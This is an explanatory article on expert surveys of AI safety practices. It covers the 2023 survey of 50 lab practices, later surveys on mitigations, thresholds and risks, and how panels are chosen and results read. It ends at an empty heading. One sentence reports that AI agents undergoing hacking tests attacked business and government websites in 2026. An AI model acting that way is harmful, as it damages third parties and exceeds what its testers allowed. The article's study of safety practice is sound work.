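# Expert surveys for identifying best practices in AI safety: panels, statements, response rates and interpretation

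## What an expert survey of AI safety practices is meant to find out

In an expert survey of AI safety practices, researchers pick people who know the field, send them a list of things AI developers could do to reduce risk, and ask how far they agree that developers should do each one. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, for example, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked respondents how far they agreed that "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." They used "AGI labs" to mean companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks). A more common term today is "frontier AI developers", for the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. When nearly all respondents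 agree with a statement, researchers treat this as evidence of an emerging best practice, meaning something that informed people think an organisation should do whether or not the law requires it.

Researchers survey experts because there is little direct evidence about which AI safety practices work. An aviation investigator can check whether a checklist prevents accidents by comparing decades of accident records. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, their safety practices are a few years old, and the worst harms those practices are meant to prevent have not happened. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) describes the effectiveness of risk-reducing measures as underexplored and identifies only one earlier study of expert consensus on AI safety practices, the 2023 survey just quoted.

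An expert survey can show how much support each safety practice has, which gives people drafting codes and standards a usable start, even if nobody can yet show that the practices work. The European AI Office, for example, had until May 2025 to develop a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI. Standards bodies such as ISO and the US agency NIST already had general guidance on managing AI risk, but someone had to work out what it should require of frontier developers. Companies can use the same survey results to look for gaps in their own practices.

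### From company experiments to law

Schuett and colleagues set out a simple model of how a company's way of working turns into a legal duty:

1. Each company tries out its own ways of managing risk.
2. People in the field come to regard some of these as best practices.
3. Standard-setting bodies draw on those practices for their standards.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

The researchers designed their survey mainly for step 2. Companies had been trying out different safety practices, and a panel of informed people could indicate which ones deserved to spread. The researchers added that the steps often run in parallel, so the findings might also help with steps 3 and 4.

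The steps can run well out of order, as they have with outside audits of AI models. California passed a transparency law for frontier AI in 2025, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that the state's choices in applying it will affect AI governance well beyond California. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further laws, one setting standards for organisations that employ AI evaluators and one creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts whether the state should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit. California had therefore reached step 4 with a basic question from step 2 still open. Researchers who run a survey for step 2 should expect legislators to read it too.

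### The working parts of a survey

Schuett and colleagues started from a list of 92 people. Such a list is called a sampling frame, and researchers either invite everyone on it or draw their respondents from it. The team chose sectors, then organisations within them, then individuals whose publications or jobs suggested relevant knowledge, and finally added some people from outside those organisations. This is purposive sampling, which means using judgement to choose people for what they know. Random sampling would work poorly here, because relevant knowledge is uneven even among AI researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, reports that many people who are highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety.

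Of the 92 people invited, 51 answered. The response rate, the share of eligible invited people who answer, was 55.4%. This figure depends on what the researchers count as an answer, since some people rate only a few statements and then stop. The people who answer make up the expert panel.

Each panel member saw a series of Likert items. A Likert item is a statement with ordered answer options. Here there were five, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", plus a separate "I don't know" option. The researchers scored the five options from −2 to 2. If four experts answer 2, 2, 1 and −1, their mean agreement is (2 + 2 + 1 − 1)/4 = 1, which corresponds to "somewhat agree", and 75% of them agree. A known problem with such items is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, which matters a good deal when every statement on the list recommends a precaution.

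Most surveys of this kind have a single round, but a Delphi study has several. Experts give ratings and reasons, read the panel's anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) chose this method for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* because data on many AI risks are limited and the field is changing quickly. They also expected repeated rounds to reduce disagreement that arises only because experts read a definition differently.

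### Five surveys and what they asked

Five surveys, published between 2023 and 2026, supply most of the worked examples in what follows.

- In the 2023 practices survey, Schuett and colleagues asked 51 experts whether AGI labs should follow each of 50 practices, to help best practices emerge.
- In the mitigations survey, Uuk and colleagues asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale risk, to help regulators and companies choose among the measures.
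- In the research-priorities survey, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 experts to rate subsets of 105 technical research areas for importance and for how much progress $10 million could buy, to help funders decide where to spend.
- In the thresholds survey, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements about thresholds, which are points fixed in advance beyond which extra precautions become necessary, to inform governments that were considering them.
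- In the risk Delphi, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts over three rounds how severe 24 AI risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who is responsible for dealing with them, to help people set priorities.

Only the 2023 practices survey consists entirely of statements about what developers should do. The thresholds survey mixes such statements with others about what governments should do and with factual claims, for instance that conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds. Respondents to the mitigations and research-priorities surveys also rated their agreement, but with claims that a measure would reduce risk or that funding would bring progress. Readers who see a figure like "80% of experts agreed" in a policy document therefore need to check which statement the experts agreed with.

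Peter Slattery, one of the researchers on the risk Delphi, told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". The panel assigned the highest responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask which precautions would work or which ones anyone should adopt, and they list this among the study's limitations.

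### Four questions behind one rating

An expert who strongly agrees with the statement about third-party audits may simply want audits to happen, believe that they catch dangerous models, have in mind what careful companies already do, or feel that colleagues would think badly of a company that refused. Her answer would be the same in each case. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had not asked for reasons. They also had not specified when developers should act, so some respondents may have read "should" as "now" and others as "some years from now".

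A researcher who cares about the difference can write a separate statement for each question:

| Question | A statement that puts it directly | Other evidence on the same question |
|---|---|---|
| What does this expert favour? | Developers should commission a third-party audit before deployment. | Little: the expert is the authority on her own view |
| Does the practice work? | A third-party audit before deployment would reduce the risk of a cyberattack. | Records of what audits caught and missed |
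| Do developers already do it? | My company had its latest model audited before release. | Audit reports and contracts |
| Does the field expect it? | Most people in this field would criticise a developer that skipped the audit. | What happens when a developer does skip it |

For third-party audits there is some evidence on all four, and the answers do not match.

In the 2023 panel, 98% of experts agreed with the statement on audits, but their support may depend on who does the auditing. In the thresholds survey, Schuett and colleagues asked who should check whether an AI system has exceeded a threshold. On a scale from −2 to 2, the mean rating was 1.28 for accredited third parties and 0.46 for a statement that named "unaccredited or accredited third-party auditors".

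In the mitigations survey, between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of risk, agreed that third-party audits before deployment would reduce that risk. These percentages measure opinions about effectiveness, and the researchers did not count dangerous models that audits had stopped. Uuk and colleagues also told respondents to assume that the law required each measure, that the company carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Real audits may have none of these advantages. Some respondents pointed to the lack of standard evaluation methods and the need for independent, competent auditors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of assessment could overlook the most consequential risks, or protect companies more than people. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up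 with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

Practice lagged well behind opinion in 2023. Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI had a public plan to commission third-party audits, but they found no similar plan from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. A company that took the 98% figure as a description of what its competitors did would have been badly misled. The gap had not closed by May 2026, when Hatheway wrote in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that third-party auditing was often limited because private companies control most of the data and computing power that auditors need. Jefferson Public Radio reported that AI agents undergoing hacking tests attacked business and government websites during 2026. It also reported that the chief executives of leading AI companies then committed to evaluation by independent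 auditors. Somebody still has to check whether those audits take place and what the auditors get to see.

The last row of the table concerns norms. A norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group think they should follow and expect one another to follow. A "should" rating speaks to the first half of that definition and leaves out the second, since an expert can favour audits while supposing that few of her colleagues do. Evidence of expectation has to come from other kinds of question, or from what people do in public. On audits the public signs grew much stronger in 2026:

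- In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, a group from more than twenty organisations, made the case for rigorous third-party assessment of leading AI companies.
- In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in favour of standards for independent evaluators.
- In the same month OpenAI supported a federal requirement for third-party audits for the first time, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, though it did not endorse the whole of the bill that contains it.

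These people were telling others what to do under their own names, so their advice is closer to a norm than an anonymous survey response is. Actual practice could still be inconsistent, and the advice doesn't show a regulator whether the audits find any problems.

### How the aim differs from a poll and from a forecast

An expert survey of AI safety practices collects considered judgements from people who know what an audit involves, to find out where those judgements have settled. An opinion poll, by contrast, estimates what a whole population thinks. Jefferson Public Radio cites a spring 2026 Carnegie Endowment poll in which roughly three in four Californians said that the government should require testing of advanced AI models. That result matters because of what it implies about the millions of Californians who weren't asked. If a pollster draws 1,000 people at random and 75% say yes,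 the margin of error at the usual 95% level is 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 2.7 percentage points. The formula assumes that the people were chosen at random. With 51 respondents from a list that the researchers compiled by judgement, it is unclear what larger population the result would describe.

Some expert surveys are closer to opinion polls. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion about highly capable AI was distributed. A wide spread of answers is as good a finding as a narrow one for that purpose, but in a survey meant to identify best practices, it mainly shows that a practice is not yet a best practice.

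Müller and Bostrom also asked when such machines would arrive, which was a forecast. Unlike "should" ratings, forecasts can be scored by anyone once the date has passed. One common rule, the Brier score, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. If the event happened, a forecaster who gave it 90% scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Scores over many questions show whose probabilities deserve attention. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a forecasting project that began in June 2025, calls people with such records "superforecasters". Most of them finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a US government forecasting tournament.

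The risk Delphi also contains forecasts. On average, its panel gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. In 2030 people will be able to check, more or less, whether such harm occurred, but a single outcome cannot show whether 21.5% was a good estimate. Saeri and colleagues caution that their panellists are specialists in AI risk and have no track record in forecasting.

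When experts rate a statement such as "developers should commission audits", they usually make both empirical and normative judgments, and no later event will show the statement to be true or false. Saeri and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of judgment when they discuss where their own panel split. They consider disagreement about who is vulnerable to a risk to be largely empirical, so better evidence could in principle resolve it. They consider disagreement about who bears responsibility to be largely normative, because it depends on how people weigh different kinds of cause and where they think liability should fall, which more data will not settle. An expert who favours audits because she thinks they catch dangerous models ought to change her mind if they turn out to miss them, but one who favours audits because he thinks no company should judge its own safety has much less reason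 to.

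## The 2023 survey of fifty safety practices from start to finish

In spring 2023, Schuett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI asked their panel to judge 50 safety practices. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and governments were starting to ask what rules AI companies should follow. The researchers knew of several projects to write guidance for developers of general-purpose AI, but of no independent effort to work out best practices for companies trying to build AGI. The 51 respondents answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023, so the results reflect their views well before the laws and audit proposals of 2025 and 2026.

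### The 92 invitations and the 51 people who answered

The researchers drew their 92 experts from AGI labs, academia, civil society (nonprofits and think tanks), and a mixed group of government, consulting firms and other technology companies. They narrowed the search from sectors to organisations to individuals, considering the number, quality and relevance of people's publications and who would be available and willing to take part.

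The 51 people who answered could tick more than one sector, and between them they made 57 choices:

| Sector | Times chosen |
|---|---|
| AGI lab | 25 |
| Academia | 13 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 7 |
| Think tank | 6 |
| Other technology company, consulting firm or other | 3 |
| Government | 0 |
| Prefer not to say | 3 |

Schuett and colleagues report the share from AGI labs as 43.9%, which is 25 of the 57 affiliations respondents chose. Those 25 people made up 49% of the 51 respondents, so about half the panel worked for the kind of company the statements were about. Thirty-two respondents were men, 14 were women and five preferred not to give their gender.

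Thirty-three respondents let the researchers publish their names, including Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, and Jason Matheny of RAND, a policy research organisation. Eleven of the 33 listed Google DeepMind as their affiliation, one listed Anthropic and none listed OpenAI. Because the other 18 respondents stayed anonymous, readers cannot tell how the 25 lab respondents were divided among the companies.

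### Thirteen days of fieldwork

The team sent each expert an invitation through Qualtrics, an online survey tool, and then a reminder. They also invited everyone on the list to a one-hour online workshop about how to create and implement safety practices, held on 5 May, three days before the survey closed. Twenty-one people came, and the seven researchers, who moderated and took notes, reminded them to fill in the survey. Some people may therefore have rated the statements after an hour of discussing the subject with colleagues. In the survey's last three days the team sent more emails, partly because they worried that spam filters had caught the earlier ones.

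Many of these people knew one another, and some were rating practices that their own employers did not follow. The researchers therefore kept the questionnaire separate from the consent form and from the place where people could leave their name and affiliation, and told respondents this before the survey began. They also promised not to publish anyone's gender, sector or written comments, since in such a small field a few details could identify a person. The ratings and analysis code are on OSF, a public repository for research materials. Outsiders can use them to recalculate the result for any practice, but not to check the comparisons between sectors.

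The median respondent took 11 minutes. Respondents answered about 45 statements on average, which leaves roughly 15 seconds per statement, including time spent reading the definitions.

### What the fifty statements looked like

Schuett and colleagues drew the statements from four sources:

- what individual labs already did, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities
- what individual labs had said they planned to do, such as commissioning third-party audits
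- proposals in the research literature, such as reporting incidents
- discussions with experts and colleagues

Most statements are short. Two examples are "AGI labs should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models" and "AGI labs should notify other labs before deploying powerful models." A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Respondents had to decide for themselves how powerful a model would have to be, how much access the red team would get, and how much notice other labs would need.

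A few statements are more specific. The internal audit statement describes a team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors. The information security statement sets the eventual standard at or above that of intelligence agencies.

All respondents had to answer 30 of the statements, although "I don't know" was an acceptable answer. The other 20 were optional, and between 36 and 39 people answered each. The researchers marked only 19 statements as optional in their list. The twentieth is evidently the statement that labs should have a chief risk officer, since only 38 people answered it.

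The respondents also read a definition of "AGI labs" that included Microsoft and Meta because those companies did similar research. The term already fit some companies awkwardly. *New Survey*, a June 2023 summary by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, pointed out that Anthropic did not use "AGI" in public and mostly wrote about "frontier models".

### Nearly everyone agreed with nearly everything

Mean agreement across the 50 statements was 1.39 on a scale from −2 to 2, a little under halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree". On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. Respondents disagreed in 103 of their 2,285 answers. For 49 of the 50 practices, more than half of respondents agreed, and for 28, more than half strongly agreed.

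These were the practices with the five highest and the five lowest means:

| Practice | Mean | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.90 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.88 | 98.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 51 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 1.80 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Restrict how people can use a model | 1.80 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 51 |
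| Commission external red teams | 1.76 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0% | 51 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.90 | 72.5% | 9.8% | 5.9% | 51 |
| Notify parties whom a model will harm | 0.89 | 55.6% | 5.6% | 22.2% | 36 |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 0.72 | 59.0% | 15.4% | 17.9% | 39 |
| Avoid jumps in capability | 0.64 | 56.8% | 16.2% | 10.8% | 37 |
| Notify other labs before deployment | 0.44 | 42.1% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 38 |

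Two more practices also reached 98%: monitoring deployed systems and their uses, and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it. On a panel of this size, 98% means 50 people out of 51. The remaining person did different things in different cases. On risk assessment before deployment, he or she chose the neutral option, on dangerous capabilities "I don't know", and on audits "somewhat disagree". (It need not have been the same person each time.)

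Some practices with quite high averages still drew disagreement. On the statement that labs should not open-source powerful models (publish them for anyone to download and run) unless they can show that doing so is safe enough, 29 people strongly agreed and seven disagreed. Seven also disagreed that labs should treat a significant update to a model much like a new model.

Notifying other labs was the only practice without majority support, and 28.9% of those who rated it chose the neutral option. Schuett and colleagues suggested that some respondents may have thought it undesirable and others impractical. They thought it might be more practical than it sounds, because OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude came out on the same day, which they considered probably not a coincidence.

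Respondents most often answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, a company-wide system for handling risks of all kinds (13 of 51 people, or 25.5%). The next highest rates were for notifying affected parties (22.2%), scrutiny by other labs (17.9%), notifying other labs (15.8%) and following information security standards (13.7%). The researchers attributed the rate for enterprise risk management to their own wording. They had given two frameworks as examples and suspected that many respondents knew neither the frameworks nor the general idea.

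The researchers excluded "I don't know" answers from the means but included them in the percentages. For enterprise risk management, 29 people agreed, which is 56.9% of all 51 respondents but 76.3% of the 38 who expressed a view. The mean of 1.00 is based only on those 38.

### Labs, academia and civil society

Schuett and colleagues report that respondents from AGI labs agreed most strongly with the practices, with a mean score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. They found statistically significant differences between the labs and each of the other groups. They take this as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse the practices more strongly.

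The detailed results in the appendix don't fit those figures. Schuett and colleagues list each sector's mean for every statement there, and the averages over all 50 statements are 1.42 for AGI labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academia slightly ahead of the labs. The lower number of responses to optional statements can't explain the difference for the labs, whose means average 1.42 on the required statements and 1.43 on the optional ones. No sensible weighting of those two averages gives 1.54. Schuett and colleagues don't reconcile the two sets of figures, so the claim that lab staff were the most supportive needs a good deal of caution.

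Some individual practices show bigger gaps:

| Practice | AGI labs | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause development if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Notify a state actor before deployment | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Register large training runs with a state actor | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Let other labs' researchers scrutinise models | 1.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

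The researchers found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single practice, so the results do not establish that lab staff preferred scrutiny by their peers to involvement by the state. The groups were very small, with only 18 lab respondents and 12 others rating scrutiny by other labs, excluding "I don't know" answers. The researchers found no significant differences between men and women either.

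### What the respondents added

At the end of the survey, the researchers asked which important practices were missing. They counted 50 further suggestions and paraphrased them to protect anonymity. Two people suggested some kind of internal review board. Two suggested a "merge and assist" clause, in which a lab promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI safely and to help it instead. Several wanted labs to be set up so that they could give up profit for the benefit of society.

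Apart from the review board and the clause, each proposal came from one person. The proposals included protecting whistleblowers, publicly predicting how often harmful incidents would occur, tracking how well models can automate AI research, capping the size of models, and limiting harm to AI systems that might turn out to be sentient. The count of 50 slightly overstates the number of new ideas, because two proposals both call for labs to produce realistic models of catastrophic risk, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that some others were variations on statements already in the survey. Nobody rated the proposals, so the survey doesn't show how much support they had.

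The workshop provided some information that the ratings could not. One participant distinguished obstacles to identifying best practices from obstacles to getting companies to follow them. The first kind included the lack of agreed criteria for audits and the speed at which the field was changing. The second kind included competitive pressure, since a lab might give up profit for safety only if its rivals did the same, and the fear that documents about known risks could become evidence in a lawsuit. Antitrust law was another worry for any practice that requires labs to cooperate. Participants also stressed enforcement, for instance through a third party that checks whether labs keep their commitments.

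### Departures from the plan, and a search for camps

Before analysing the answers, the researchers had preregistered the study, meaning that they had put their planned analyses on record in advance. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the attractive ones. In an appendix, Schuett and colleagues describe three departures from the plan:

1. They reported some summary figures that they had not planned, such as the number of practices with majority support.
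2. They dropped the planned regressions on sector and gender, which would have estimated the effect of each on people's ratings, because the sample was too small. They relied on simpler planned tests instead, with a correction for running many tests at once.
3. They dropped one planned test, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, because another planned test suited the data better.

None of this looks suspicious, although the first departure means that a headline result, majority support for all practices but one, was not in the original plan. That result is a simple count that anyone can redo from the published table.

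The researchers also ran a planned cluster analysis to see whether the panel contained distinct camps, for example one that favoured openness and another that favoured secrecy. They removed people whose sector or gender was missing, converted those two characteristics into numbers, and put all the variables on a similar scale. They then used k-means clustering, which sorts people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to the centre of their group. The researchers tried every number of groups from two to ten, and two standard checks indicated four groups.

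When the researchers plotted the four groups in two dimensions, the groups were poorly separated. They suggested that the sample might be too small, that the variables might be badly scaled, or that the real groups might have shapes that k-means cannot detect. The result shows neither that the panel agreed nor that it had four factions. With about 50 people and roughly as many variables, the analysis had little chance of finding distinct groups even if they existed.

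### The limitations the researchers listed

Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that their panel of 51 people was too small for reliable comparisons between groups. They were less worried about how well it represented the field, because they thought their list of 92 names covered a large share of the leading experts. Still, they had probably missed some experts and favoured people they knew, and those who answered may have differed from those who did not. They had also looked mainly for people with a record in AGI safety and governance. They recommended that future surveys include junior researchers and people from fields such as safety engineering, aviation and nuclear power.

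They also listed problems with the statements. The survey had to be short, so its list of statements was incomplete. Besides the two statements with confusing examples, a third was worded more softly than the rest. It said that labs "should strongly consider" offering powerful models only through an interface that lets users send requests without obtaining a copy of the model. Agreement might have been lower if it had simply said "should". The missing reasons and missing time frame affected all 50 statements, not only the one on audits.

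The most important limitation was that the researchers had deliberately kept the statements abstract. They suspected that people would have agreed less if each statement had spelled out exactly how to carry out the practice. But they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because a survey can first establish which general ideas have broad support, and experts can then work out the details in longer discussions. On this view, a standards body can take the 98% agreement on third-party audits as a sign that audits are worth working on, but it still has to decide who should do them, what they should cover and what happens when a model fails.

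Outside reviewers saw the same weakness and were more concerned about it. Pacchiardi and Reinstein (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two evaluators for The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, rated the paper highly. But *Unjournal evaluation of Towards best practices in AGI safety* quotes criticism that the panel may have leaned towards safety-minded people and that the statements captured only agreement in principle.

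The researchers wanted larger and more systematic panels, surveys of the public, and studies of the reasons behind experts' ratings. The thresholds survey, which had the same lead author, met some of these aims. Schuett and colleagues kept the five-point scale but invited 379 people, gave respondents space to explain their ratings, and also ran a public consultation.

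## Choosing and recruiting the expert panel

The thresholds survey invited about four times as many people as the 2023 survey. A longer list helps only if the added people know something that those on the shorter list did not. To choose a panel, researchers have to define the expertise the question needs, write eligibility rules, list organisations and people by sector, fill gaps in the list, recruit, and record who is missing.

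### Deciding what the panel needs to know

Rating a statement such as "developers should commission a third-party audit" takes several kinds of knowledge. One person may know what auditors can detect in a model, another may know how an audit affects a release date, and a third may know how auditors in banking have missed serious problems. Few people know all of this, so researchers usually recruit specialists and must then decide whether each one should rate every statement.

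Uuk and colleagues recruited from five fields: AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Respondents from all five fields rated the measures against all four types of risk. Only about 12 of the 76 respondents specialised in CBRN risks, so most of the ratings on those risks came from people in other fields.

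In the research-priorities survey and the risk Delphi, people rated only areas they said they knew. This reduces uninformed answers, but someone who has spent years on a risk may be unusually worried about it, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. It also leaves fewer raters for each area. Of their 272 experts, between 34 and 163 rated each risk.

Researchers can let every panelist rate every safety practice on the list, ask how well each panelist knows the subject, and report the ratings from better-informed panelists separately. If 90% of the panel but only 60% of its security specialists agree with a security practice, a standards body needs to know both figures.

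### Writing eligibility rules

Saeri and colleagues set eligibility criteria that they could check with screening questions. A person needed either at least two years in a relevant role, for example at an AI research lab, a policy think tank or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial contributions on AI governance and risk. Policy documents and well-circulated preprints counted as well as journal articles.

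A written rule lets outsiders see why someone was chosen and makes it harder for researchers to relax the criteria for people they like. But this rule is rather narrow. A regulator with two years in an AI agency and no publications qualifies, while an air accident investigator with twenty years' experience is excluded unless she has also written about AI, even though she may know more about incident reporting than anyone on the panel.

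Other teams relied more on judgement. Uuk and colleagues looked for influential publications, leadership roles in professional organisations and participation in major AI conferences, and 94% of the people on their list had relevant publications. The outside researchers whom Schuett and colleagues invited to the thresholds survey had a median of 2,250 citations, and the least cited had 110. Using judgement allows teams to include people with unusual careers, but publication records favour senior academics over people like an engineer who runs a company's pre-release tests and may not publish what she learns. For a survey of safety practices, it makes more sense to treat publications as only one way to qualify, and to also accept several years of relevant work inside or outside AI.

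### Five ways to find people

Each team found its panel in a different way:

| Route | Survey | What speaks for it | Bias it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own knowledge of a small field | 2023 practices survey | It is quick and can include influential people who publish little | Towards people the researchers know |
| Searches across five risk domains | Mitigations survey | It brings in specialists from outside AI safety | Towards people with visible publications |
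| An existing expert network plus outside researchers | Thresholds survey | The network already mixes sectors and countries | Towards people already engaged in AI policy |
| Authors of cited papers | Research-priorities survey | Readers can trace why people were on the list | Towards academics, who then rate their own fields |
| Invitations, referrals, an open form and professional networks | Risk Delphi | It reaches people unknown to the researchers | Towards people worried about AI, and their colleagues |

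Researchers still influence who is on the panel when they search more widely. Uuk and colleagues compiled their 303 names from Google Scholar, papers they considered influential, recommendations from peers, and their professional networks. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, so some of those contacts may have shared its concerns.

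For the thresholds survey, 268 of the 379 names came from the OECD.AI expert community, an informal group that advises the OECD on AI policy. The other 111 were AI researchers at places such as MIT, OpenAI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The network gave the team a good mix of sectors, with academia, the public sector, the private sector and civil society each supplying between 21% and 26% of those who stated a sector. But people who advise governments on AI may be more inclined than their colleagues to think that policy tools such as thresholds are useful.

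O'Brien and colleagues chose example publications for each of their 105 research areas, then invited the first authors and some of the co-authors. Because the questionnaire and the invitation list came largely from the same papers, both are likely to miss an area so neglected that hardly anyone publishes on it. This method also produced a narrow panel. Of the 43 people who described themselves, 84% worked in machine learning or computer science and 7% in public policy.

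Saeri and colleagues recruited through four channels: emails to people in a database of conference attendees, authors and referrals; nominations from participants (snowball sampling); a public form; and professional networks. They could track results only for the first two, which produced 163 respondents, suggesting that around 100 of the 272 came through the form or the networks. They warn that people who put themselves forward may be more concerned about AI risk than experts in general. Screening questions don't solve this, because they check respondents' experience rather than their opinions.

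A team that recruits experts in more than one way should record how each respondent was recruited. It can then check whether volunteers give higher ratings than people picked from a list, and report the gap if they do.

### Filling gaps and recording who is missing

Two months into their fieldwork, O'Brien and colleagues invited 45 more experts to fill categories with few responses. They had spread their outreach fairly evenly across categories, but responses were uneven, and 29 of the 105 areas still received too few ratings to be ranked.

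Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics for *Studying People to Study AI*. They recruited mainly from the attendees of one conference, but also posted open calls on social media and searched for authors in fields with few respondents. For instance, they wrote to recent authors in the journal *Minds and Machines* to find ethicists and philosophers, but still ended up with only 10, compared with 32 technical researchers. This imbalance could matter because technical researchers in the survey valued studies with human participants less than researchers who study AI's social effects did. One interviewee also thought the conference leaned towards AI safety over AI ethics because "the safety groups have money and presence".

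In all these surveys, it was hard to recruit many experts from outside Europe and North America. Saeri and colleagues recruited experts from 37 countries, including researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, but 79% of their panel came from those two regions. In the mitigations survey, 88% of respondents lived in the EU, the US or the UK. This may matter little for a statement about testing models for dangerous capabilities, but it matters much more for a statement that developers should notify a state actor, because the answer is likely to depend on which state the respondent has in mind.

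Panels also tend to lack the safety engineers and aviation specialists whom Schuett and colleagues wanted in future surveys. In the mitigations survey, many respondents favoured incident reporting and compared it to successful reporting systems in industries such as aviation. Someone who has run an aviation reporting system could explain what persuades pilots to report their own mistakes.

Researchers should keep a log of everyone they considered, with each person's sector, region, recruitment route and outcome (not eligible, no address found, declined, no reply or answered). They can publish the totals without naming anyone. Uuk and colleagues did something close to this when they compared the people they invited with those who answered. Industry made up 17.2% of those invited (roughly 52 people) and 7.9% of those who answered (roughly 6). Without this comparison, readers might have assumed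 the team had hardly tried to reach companies.

### Sector balance and conflicts of interest

Developers' staff know things that outsiders mostly have to guess, such as how long a test takes and which teams would have to change their work. In the mitigations survey, at least 91% of respondents considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible, but only about six respondents worked in industry. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed practical views on feasibility.

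The same staff have an interest in the answer, because safety practices cost money, delay products and expose a company to outside scrutiny. That interest can also lead them to favor a practice, since a large company may welcome an expensive one that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

Academics and nonprofit staff are independent of the companies but have interests of their own. In a survey meant to guide funders, O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers whether another $10 million would bring progress in the areas they knew best. Of the 53 respondents, 52 identified at least one area as both important and tractable. They may well be right, but many were in effect judging whether their own field should be funded. Likewise, a professional auditor may sincerely support mandatory audits and also earn a living from them.

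The mix of sectors on a panel can change the result considerably. One statement in the thresholds survey was that governments should use training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, to identify systems that need further scrutiny. On a scale from −2 to 2, private-sector respondents gave it a mean of −0.167, and everyone else gave it 0.788. With the same average ratings from each group, a panel with 20% of its members from the private sector would have a mean of 0.2 × (−0.167) + 0.8 × 0.788 = 0.60. At 50% the mean would be 0.31, and at 80% it would be 0.02, close to neutral.

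We cannot tell from these figures whether private-sector respondents were protecting their employers or knew more about the weaknesses of compute thresholds. "Private sector" also covers far more than frontier developers. Since no share of developers on a panel is obviously correct, researchers should report each sector's mean beside the overall mean, at least where the groups are large enough.

Readers need to know the panellists' affiliations to judge the risk Delphi's finding that developers and governance bodies bear the most responsibility. Many panellists are co-authors of the paper, and few if any co-authors list a frontier developer as their affiliation. Staff at those developers might have divided the responsibility differently, or they might have agreed.

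People with several jobs complicate all these counts. Letting respondents tick several sectors, as in 2023, records both jobs of a professor who also works for a lab, but can put her in two of the groups being compared. In the thresholds survey, respondents chose the sector that described them best, which keeps the groups separate but hides the second job. A better approach is to ask for the main employer and then, in a separate question, about any pay, shares or grants from a developer in the past three years. Each person then counts once, and the researchers can repeat the analysis without those who have financial ties.

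Survey organisers should also disclose their funding and competing interests. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the risk Delphi and reviewed its design, and two co-authors list the bank as their affiliation. Saeri and colleagues disclose the funding, report that the bank had no influence on data collection or analysis, and declare that the core team had no competing interests.

### Anonymity and pressure from employers

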